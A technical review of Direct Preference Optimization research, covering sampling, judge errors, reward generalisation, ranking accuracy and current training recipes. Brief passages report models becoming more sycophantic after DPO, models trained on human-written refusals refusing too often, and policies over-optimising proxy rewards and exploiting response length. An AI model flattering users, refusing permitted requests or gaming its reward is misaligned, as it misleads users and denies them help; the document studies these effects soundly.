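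Many developers obtain contrast by comparing the best of K samples with another response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* finds that, in its Gaussian model, this strengthens gradients and increases curvature when the policy is far from the ideal answer. Near the ideal answer, curvature falls by at least a quarter when K is large. Gradients there seem to weaken too, since setting K = 1 in the paper's formula gives 2/√π, or 1.13, for ordinary sampling, while the figure for best-of-K falls towards 0.80 as K grows. The paper reports that gradients still benefit, but it uses a baseline of 1/√π for ordinary sampling, which seems to be half the correct value. In this model, best-of-K helps early in training and slows it later.

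The paper's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model produced modest gains. Replacing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples gave a 52.7% win rate against DPO on the original data. A second round had a win rate of 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against DPO on the original data.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) look instead for prompts worth labelling. They define preference variance as the variance of the win probability across pairs of responses the model might give to a prompt. It is at most 0.25, and is zero if every comparison is even. They prove that the norm of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, where the variance is computed from the model's implicit rewards.

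This cannot be right when labels are informative. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so this variance is zero and the bound would rule out any learning. The idea works if the variance comes from the judge's preferences. For on-policy pairs at the start of training, the expected gradient is then at most

β · G · √v,

where v is the variance of the judge's win probability and G is the largest difference between two responses' gradients. Guo and colleagues already estimate the variance with an external reward model when they select prompts, so their method fits this corrected version better than their theorem. Their own bound for that case adds an error term that exceeds 0.25, the largest possible variance, once the implicit and external rewards differ by more than 0.125 on any response.

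They split each dataset by preference variance and trained models on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
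| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The order is consistent, though some gaps are tiny. Selecting by variance also beat selecting by the largest reward gap in six further comparisons, by 1 to 2 points in unadjusted win rate.

Guo and colleagues' most striking result is that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, with the dataset's original labels, gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. But they evaluated the full run only every 2,000 steps, an interval over five times as long as the entire 10% run. The results table also doesn't include a run on a random 10% of prompts, so shorter training could explain the improvement.

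### Judge errors and narrower output

Better coverage brings the model closer to the judge's preferences, whether or not they are right. If a judge overrates a response by 0.2 relative to its alternatives, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy makes that response e², or about 7.4, times too likely relative to them. More rounds do not increase this factor if the reference stays fixed, but three rounds raise it to e⁶, or about 400, if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) identifies the same mechanism as a cause of over-optimisation in iterative DPO, because errors in one round's model become part of the next round's objective.

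Kim and colleagues found limited experimental evidence that refreshing the reference model can be harmful. They tested REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward and uses the previous model as its reference. Its length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted most or part of the reward already learned kept improving, reaching 44.1%.

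Training a model on repeated samples of its own output can narrow that output even when the judge is perfect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this for GRPO on a task with three equally correct answers. One answer happened to appear more often in the samples, training made it more likely, and the model eventually gave only that answer. The others became too rare in the samples to receive a useful gradient.

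DPO with a fixed reference gives some protection against equally good responses drifting apart in probability. If the ratio of their probabilities moves away from the reference ratio, their implicit rewards differ, and a comparison between them pushes the ratio back. But this correction requires both responses to appear in the data. With two samples per prompt in each of five rounds, a response with a probability of 1% has less than a 10% chance of appearing. Refreshing the reference removes the protection, because the drifted probabilities become the new baseline.

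On-policy rejected responses cause less squeezing, and sampling from the current model better covers the responses it is likely to give. Mixing in responses from a fixed, more varied source reduces that coverage somewhat, but it keeps rare responses in the comparisons and makes cycling less likely.

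## How learned preferences carry over to new prompts and responses

A preference dataset contains only a tiny share of the possible responses. The simplest way to check what a model has learned is to measure its margin accuracy on held-out comparisons. Researchers often compare this with the accuracy of an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that scores each complete response.

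### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same data. They used three models released in 2023 or 2024 (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three training sets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets with different prompts and responses. The figures are averages over the three models.

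| Training set | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic-HH | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model tied overall. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in all nine combinations of model and training set, by 2.8 points on average. Changing datasets had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one.

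Lin and colleagues also tested changes in prompts and changes in responses separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change only the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two Llama 3 models, and had GPT-4 judge them. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

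There were exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 60.1% on the original RewardBench and the explicit reward model scored 56.3%. When it was trained on Anthropic-HH, the explicit reward model led by 6.9 points.

The gap between explicit and implicit reward models can grow when developers use them to label new data. Over two further rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma-2B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

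### The dependence on particular tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to the way the implicit reward depends on individual tokens. An explicit reward is u·h, where h is the hidden embedding after the model has processed the whole response and u is a trained vector. If only u changes, one step on a pair changes the reward of another response in proportion to

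h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. The particular tokens matter only through these embeddings, which tend to reflect meaning.

The implicit reward instead sums the log-probabilities of individual tokens, each based on the embedding of the text before it. If training changes only the output layer, the effect of one token on another again depends on the coefficient α from the analysis of likelihood displacement. α is positive when the two tokens are identical, and usually negative when they differ but each is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

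For example, suppose the rater prefers "Yes" to "No", and a single number represents the embedding after each answer. The table leaves out factors that all the changes in a row share.

| | Yes | Sure | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Embedding after the answer | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Change in explicit reward | +2 | +1.6 | −2 | −1.8 |
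| Change in implicit reward | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The explicit reward is now higher for "Sure" than for "Never", although neither answer appeared in the data. Their implicit rewards fall by the same amount, so the margin between them stays at zero.

Razin and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training, assuming fixed embeddings, single-token responses, a small enough learning rate and a training set that both models can fit perfectly. Training changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the training responses, so the probability ratio between any two other tokens never changes. If ties count as half correct, margin accuracy on pairs of these other tokens is therefore exactly 50% at every step.

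The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that the explicit reward model converges to the maximum-margin direction, so it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. This helps only if the embeddings already separate good responses from bad ones. The result is compatible with Im and Li's guarantee, which applies to new prompts with familiar response tokens, and only until a margin could reach log 3.

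Full fine-tuning breaks the assumption that embeddings are fixed. The embedding before the answer also moves, as in the earlier example with "No" and "Never", and the logit of each unseen token changes according to the direction of its output vector. A preference could carry over to new tokens or reverse on them, so the exact figure of 50% no longer applies.

### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

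In a controlled test with full fine-tuning, Razin and colleagues took statements from the persona dataset and wrote four responses that agreed with them and four that disagreed. They trained four small language models to prefer agreement, both as explicit reward models and as implicit ones, then tested them on paraphrases of the eight responses. Both kinds ranked every original pair correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones got only about 2% right, preferring the disagreeing response in nearly every pair.

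An accuracy of 2% is far worse than the 50% in the theorem and means the implicit rewards almost always favoured disagreement. The negative values of α could cause this, since the effects on longer responses need not cancel. But this is an extreme case, because with only eight distinct responses in training, a model can fit the data by memorising their wording.

Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase UltraFeedback's test responses or translate them into French and Spanish.

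| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models handled changes of wording better, as the theory suggests. But the implicit rewards led by 10 points when models trained on UltraFeedback judged mathematics and code. Reliance on tokens doesn't explain that lead, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open.

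Lin and colleagues found the opposite on similar material. Their Gemma-2B models, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one. The two studies' results also differ on UltraFeedback's own test pairs, where the explicit reward led by 1.7 points in one study and 10.6 in the other. The studies used different models and training settings, so the gap between explicit and implicit rewards probably depends heavily on such choices.

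*RMGAP*, the 2026 benchmark of diverse preferences, allows a closer comparison than the earlier one because it includes two Tülu 3 models with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. Each item has four responses in different styles, and each response is the right answer to a different prompt. A reward that ignored the prompt would therefore score 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of the four. *RMGAP* reports 55.4% and 31.1% for the DPO model's implicit reward, which means that it barely distinguished which response suited the prompt. The explicit reward model scored 62.7% and 39.3%.

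### Rival explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. This counters some researchers' suggestion that implicit rewards do worse because DPO must teach the model to do both. Multiplying the reference policy's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, gives a policy whose implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one. But the chance of generating a correct response grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a chance of one in a trillion becomes about one in 45 million.

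This proves only that such a policy exists. The researchers tested whether training finds one, using Pythia-1B and a task in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Each prompt described a graph, and the preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, but the model generated no correct cycles.

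Razin and colleagues also tested whether two other differences between the rewards explained the gap, by training explicit reward models on the embeddings of all intermediate tokens and by removing the reference policy from the implicit reward. Neither difference accounted for the gap. These results make the token-based explanation more plausible, though the researchers expect other factors to contribute.

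### When the model still favours the rejected response

A positive margin doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Chen and colleagues measured low ranking accuracies in models trained with RLHF as well as DPO. On the same validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, and two chat models trained with RLHF ranked 40% correctly. Reference models were often poor at ranking too, and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses hardly helped.

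As before, c is the log of the ratio of y⁻'s probability to y⁺'s under the reference policy. The loss threshold for a correct ranking corresponds to a margin of βc. At the ideal solution, the margin equals the true reward gap, so βc also determines how strongly raters must agree for even a perfectly trained model to reverse the reference policy's order. The table assumes β = 0.1.

| Reference gap c | Margin needed | Loss must fall below | Raters who must prefer y⁺ |
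|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 46.7 | 4.67 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

Gaps of this size are common because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to reverse had much longer responses. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs based on UltraFeedback, which is why the table includes that value.

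### A shared optimum with the wrong order

Chen and colleagues show that, in the optimal policy shared by DPO and RLHF, the log-probability gap between y⁺ and y⁻ equals the reference policy's gap plus Δr/β, where Δr is the true reward gap. If the reference policy favours the rejected response y⁻ by a log-probability gap c greater than Δr/β, the optimal policy still favours y⁻. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in this case, although they accept in their appendix that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid for any ranking.

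The proof starts from π* and slightly raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻. This lowers the DPO loss, which would mean that π* cannot be DPO's optimum. But the calculation counts only comparisons in which y⁺ is preferred. It also never uses the assumption that the reference policy is badly wrong, so it would also apply to pairs that the reference policy orders correctly. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, in which π* is DPO's optimum for those pairs.

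With realistic labels, the ideal policy can still favour y⁻, as in the earlier example. Raters prefer y⁺ 60% of the time, β is 1, and the reference policy makes y⁻ twice as likely as y⁺. The ideal margin is 0.405, but the two responses would be equally likely only at a margin of 0.693.

| Labels | Loss at margin 0.405 | Loss at margin 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| y⁺ wins 60% of comparisons | 0.673 | 0.683 |
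| y⁺ wins every comparison | 0.511 | 0.405 |

When the labels match the raters' preferences, ranking the pair correctly raises the DPO loss. DPO and RLHF therefore remain equivalent, with a shared optimum, π*, that ranks the pair wrongly. If the preferred response wins every comparison in the data, DPO has no finite optimum, so it moves past π* and eventually ranks the pair correctly. A reward model fitted to the same labels would have no finite optimum either.

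Yang and colleagues warn that training can get trapped where the model has improved on the reference policy but still favours y⁻. The gradient weight falls in this region, from 0.5 at the start of training to σ(−βc) where the order changes. For β = 0.1, the weight at that point is 0.27 if c is 10 and 0.009 if c is 46.7. Progress can therefore become extremely slow, though the gradient on the pair still raises y⁺ relative to y⁻.

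They also report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average value of Δr/β in this calculation was only 0.20, so the average Δr was 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.02 means raters prefer y⁺ 50.5% of the time. Either the preferences were almost evenly split or, more likely, the reward scores were not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs the model initially ranked wrongly, and provides little information about the true optimum.

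### Forcing the preferred order

To correct the ranking, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It adds γ times the average of log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) to the RLHF objective, which leads them to the loss

−log σ( m − γ·[ 1/π_ref(y⁺|x) + 1/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ).

This is DPO with a larger target margin. According to the paper, a large enough γ puts every training pair in the right order at the optimum, but that guarantee doesn't extend to new pairs.

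The derivation has a serious problem, because the new RLHF objective has no maximum. As the probability of y⁻ approaches zero, −γ·log π(y⁻|x) grows without limit, while the KL penalty stays finite. The theorem's "optimal policy" is only a point where the gradient is zero.

The printed loss is also hard to apply to whole responses. If every token in two 100-token responses has a probability of 0.9, and γ is 0.25 as in the experiments, the subtracted term is about 19,000. The gradient weight would then stay near 1 for every pair, removing the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary to prevent degenerate text. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

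CPO nevertheless outperformed DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO, and a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9%. In another test, Yang and colleagues worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20–40% of the dataset. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were then 15–17%, compared with 24–28% for CPO.

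These results suggest that larger target margins help when the reference policy is poor. Choosing γ = 0.25 may make CPO look better than it is, since that value was also the best of seven on AlpacaEval 2. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-adjusted win rate was 34.0% at γ = 0.25 and 26.5% at γ = 0.10.

A second method, E-CPOC, starts from a hard constraint that the log-probability gap must be at least γ. It sets the unknown reward gap to zero when calculating the correction, so it needs no reward model. If the reference gap is −10, Δr/β is 4 and γ is 1, the final gap is −6 under ordinary RLHF, 1 under the hard constraint and, ignoring a small smoothing term, 5 under E-CPOC. Yang and colleagues call E-CPOC equivalent to the constrained problem, but the result they describe is only that E-CPOC's gap is at least as large. They did not test E-CPOC experimentally.

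### From accurate comparisons to better text

A positive margin means that when the model produces one of the two responses, that response is more likely to be the preferred one than it was under the reference policy. As Wills and colleagues caution, accuracy alone does not establish that generated responses have improved, and this holds even when every test response comes from the reference policy.

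Suppose that policy gives ten responses equal probability. Nine have true rewards from 0.50 to 0.58, in steps of 0.01, and the tenth has a reward of 0. After training, the implicit rewards of the nine, up to a shared constant, run from 0 to 0.08 in the right order, but the tenth has an implicit reward of 0.30. Of the 45 pairs, 36 are in the right order, so margin accuracy is 80%. At β = 0.1, however, the model produces the worst response 59% of the time, and average reward falls from 0.49 to 0.22. Margin accuracy doesn't reflect this fall because it counts every misordered pair equally, whereas a response's probability grows exponentially with its implicit reward.

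Selecting the best of several responses also exposes errors at the top of the ranking. On *RMGAP*, the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy (70%) picked the right response from four only 49% of the time.

Reported accuracies can also mix different measures. *AgenticGen* (2026) describes a system that generates advertising videos and uses business results to decide which outputs are preferred. It reports that preference accuracy rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for choosing strategies and from 50.6% to 58.3% for writing drafts, but the first figure in each pair is ranking accuracy before DPO and the second is margin accuracy after it. The figures therefore don't show whether the model's ranking improved. A reference policy's margins are all zero, which makes its margin accuracy always 50%, so the higher figures after DPO mean that the margins became informative.

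*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another preference-training method, treats the sign of a method's score difference as equivalent to the ranking for most DPO-style losses. This equivalence does not hold for DPO's reward margin. The paper tracks training with ranking accuracy because win rates take a lot of resources to measure, but it says ranking accuracy predicts performance only within a certain range of KL divergence.

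Chen and colleagues, who identified that limit, tested it a second way by multiplying the reference term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2. As in their ordinary DPO run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together only in models whose weights stayed close to their starting values.

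## How practical training compares with the assumptions

In most of the theorems, DPO learns human preferences from one fixed set of comparisons. Developers who publish their methods now use it mainly as one of several training stages, and both the responses and the labels usually come from other models.

### DPO in current pipelines

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on two open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, gives the most detailed recent recipe. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on over 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses about 21,000 pairs of whole research sessions to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. DPO is therefore still in use, at least for open models. Developers of proprietary models publish too little to show whether they use it.

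DPO usually comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI both follow this order. Xu and colleagues put DPO after reinforcement learning instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage for a 32-billion-parameter chat model:

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
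|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. On AIME, reinforcement learning added more than twice as much as DPO. The table does not show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO. However, *Olmo 3* reports that, for the version of the model that reasons before answering, reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised training.

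*OLMo* (2024) ran DPO for three epochs with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but one epoch is now standard. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the learning rate between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found that its models needed much higher rates. The settings below come from Xu and colleagues and from *WildTrace* (2026), which reran the DPO stage of Olmo 3.

| Run | Data | Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | β |
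|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, rerun | About 260,000 pairs | 1 | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline | 245,898 pairs | 1 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online | 242,688 prompts | 1 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |

### What length normalisation changes

The values of 5 and 25 look enormous beside the usual 0.1, but they belong to a different loss. As *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, the Olmo version divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|:

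m = β · ( log[π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] / |y⁺| − log[π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] / |y⁻| ).

Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. If both responses have 500 tokens, a β of 5 therefore has the same effect as 0.01 in ordinary DPO, and 25 the same as 0.05. *Tulu 3* tested three losses and adopted length-normalised DPO because it was the only one that improved on the starting model overall. The other two were ordinary DPO and SimPO, which has no reference policy.

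Length normalisation changes the optimum. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, with full coverage and a model that can express any policy, the loss is now lowest at

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x)) / β ),

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is generally not π*, because length now multiplies the effect of reward. At β = 5, a response whose reward is 0.1 above c(x) becomes 7.4 times as likely if it has 100 tokens, and 55 times as likely if it has 200. The equivalence with RLHF therefore fails whenever responses differ in length.

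Normalisation also affects likelihood displacement. A small step moves the parameters along g⁺/|y⁺| − g⁻/|y⁻|, so the preferred response loses probability only if the overlap ρ exceeds |y⁻|/|y⁺|, compared with a threshold of 1 in ordinary DPO. If the rejected response is twice as long as the preferred one, the threshold rises to 2, which should prevent some of the displacement that long rejected responses cause.

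### Labels from models

The sample-size theorems assume that each label is an independent draw from human preferences. In the recipes described here, few labels come from people. *Index SLM Technical Report* mentions manual annotation only for instruction-following constraints. Its writing pairs rely on a reward model.

About half the preference pairs for Olmo 3's chat models are made without judging the individual responses. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one writes the rejected response. Developers call this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality within each pair. It may help even when training on the preferred responses alone does not. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised training on the larger model's reasoning made the Olmo model worse, while training on the same responses paired with much weaker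 ones made it better.

The score that Pukdee and colleagues derived for independent sources, log(p⁺/p⁻), offers an explanation. Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the larger and smaller models' probabilities of producing a response. The ideal DPO policy, without length normalisation, is then proportional to

π_ref · (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β).

Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong response, and the reference policy answers correctly 90% of the time, the larger model 80% and the smaller one 20%. Supervised training on the larger model's answers would lower the reference policy's accuracy to 80%. DPO at β = 1 would multiply the reference policy's odds of being correct by 16, raising its accuracy to 99.3%.

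The score rewards anything that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, whether or not people want it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on delta-learning pairs. This is consistent with the score rewarding unwanted differences between the models, although the two sets also differ in which models wrote the responses.

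Xu and colleagues use a judge for all their pairs. For offline training, 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters write responses, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair.

Selecting the highest-scoring response favours responses that the judge has overrated. If 12 responses are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is on average 1.6 standard deviations of that error too high. More data would average out independent random errors, but not a bias that the judge applies to every prompt. Direct measurements of label error in these datasets are hard to find. The disagreement between MultiPref's experts concerns human labels, so it is weak evidence of a single model's systematic errors.

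Developers disagree about which pairs work best. Xu and colleagues follow earlier work that found that the highest–lowest rule works best. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), however, rejecting a response two standard deviations below the average score gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.1%, compared with 43.1% for rejecting the worst response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and that contrast between the two responses helps mainly by raising that quality. Olmo 3's developers got no benefit from judged pairs until they lowered the quality of the rejected responses, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

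The source of the preferred response can matter as well as its quality. *Index SLM Technical Report* compared refusals written by people with refusals that the model itself wrote under a special instruction. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on the self-written refusals avoided both problems. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which also used the model's own responses, the trained model refused too rarely, but most of the training pairs contained two refusals.

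### Whether the kernel stays constant

Several results, including the maximum-margin limit, assume that a model's gradients stay as they were at the start of training. Luo and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a kernel method based on this assumption performed about as well as fine-tuning. Later measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly changed in direction, with a cosine similarity to the original kernel above 0.99.

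How much the kernel changes also depends on the type of training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, measured on 256 examples, and supervised fine-tuning changed it more. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a regulariser to keep training close to linear, which would be unnecessary if ordinary fine-tuning always stayed close to linear.

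None of these measurements concerns DPO, and even a stable overall kernel would not show that features stay fixed under DPO, because DPO's margins depend on differences between gradients. These differences can change a lot while the kernel as a whole hardly moves. Suppose g⁺ and g⁻ both have length 1 and their inner product falls from 0.98 to 0.94. The cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is 0.9998, but ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which determines how fast the margin grows, triples from 0.04 to 0.12. Im and Li found that full DPO training moved the embeddings of opposed statements further apart, which is more direct evidence against fixed features.

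### Long responses and short runs

Im and Li's accuracy guarantee applies to one-token responses, so it covers none of the training runs described here. Xu and colleagues allow sequences of up to 4,096 tokens in offline training, and Olmo 3's reasoning models learn from pairs of complete reasoning traces.

Separability is more plausible, because a dataset with one pair per prompt and one label per pair contains no direct contradictions. But separability rules out the other assumption, exact minimisation.

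Developers do not try to reach a minimum. The offline Apertus run takes about 1,900 updates and the online 8B run takes 948. Olmo 3's developers tune dataset size because they found that stopping early improved the model. They choose among runs using benchmark scores and sample outputs they read themselves. Barla and colleagues note that validation loss would be a poor substitute.

### Quality rises and then falls

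Early stopping helps because it limits over-optimisation, which researchers first measured carefully in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated one reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and trained policies to maximise an imperfect proxy for it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the initial rise as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. A short calculation shows why. Let the policy be proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r̂), where r̂ is the proxy reward and t is small. The KL divergence is then about t²·Var(r̂)/2, and the true reward r rises by about t·Cov(r, r̂). Eliminating t gives

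gain ≈ corr(r, r̂) · sd(r) · √(2·KL).

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward sets the initial speed of improvement. The formula no longer holds once the policy produces responses on which the two rewards disagree.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in training without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches 1. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

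For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. A smaller β allowed more divergence. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with the loosest constraints, the win rate peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then declined while the divergence kept growing. The decline began before the model had seen most of the data, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain it.

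The smallest model diverged most and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest was more resistant and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. IPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did at the same β, as expected from its finite target.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from the earlier RLHF work:

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d), with d = √KL and constants a and b.

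If R is the gain over the reference model, the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. A model would then lose all its gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not establish the curve's exact shape.

As the preferred responses lost probability, win rates followed a similar curve, first improving and then getting worse. Some drop in the probability of preferred responses is almost unavoidable when the reference model has already learned to imitate them. The average log-ratio on those responses is then close to −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive, so any substantial change to the policy, even a beneficial one, lowers it.

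Comparable KL curves for recent large models are hard to find. Early stopping was important for Olmo 3, which suggests that the problem persists, but *Olmo 3* does not relate early stopping to KL divergence. Methods such as χPO and PEPO are designed to prevent over-optimisation, but none of the recipes described here uses them.

### Length exploitation

Raters and judges often prefer longer responses, and DPO can amplify that tendency. Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DPO-trained models kept writing longer responses after their true win rate had stopped improving. In their own experiments, response length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger two, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest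 features that predict the label.

With a length penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it still over-optimised and did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence. DPO can evidently exploit features other than length.

Olmo 3's developers adjusted the preference data to encourage shorter answers, but Xu and colleagues found that online DPO alone made their 70-billion-parameter model's responses too short and brittle. They therefore added an offline stage before it. With both stages, the average response grew from 253 tokens after reinforcement learning to 495, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. The model still followed instructions about as well, with scores staying within one point. Repetitive or degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%, whereas Ren and Sutherland expected too much DPO to increase repetition.

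### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

In the newest comparison, *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that GRPO scored only 0.0021 higher than supervised training combined with DPO. However, the runs also differed in other ways, according to the report.

Xu and colleagues compare methods from the same supervised 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations with several turns.

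| Training after the supervised stage | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

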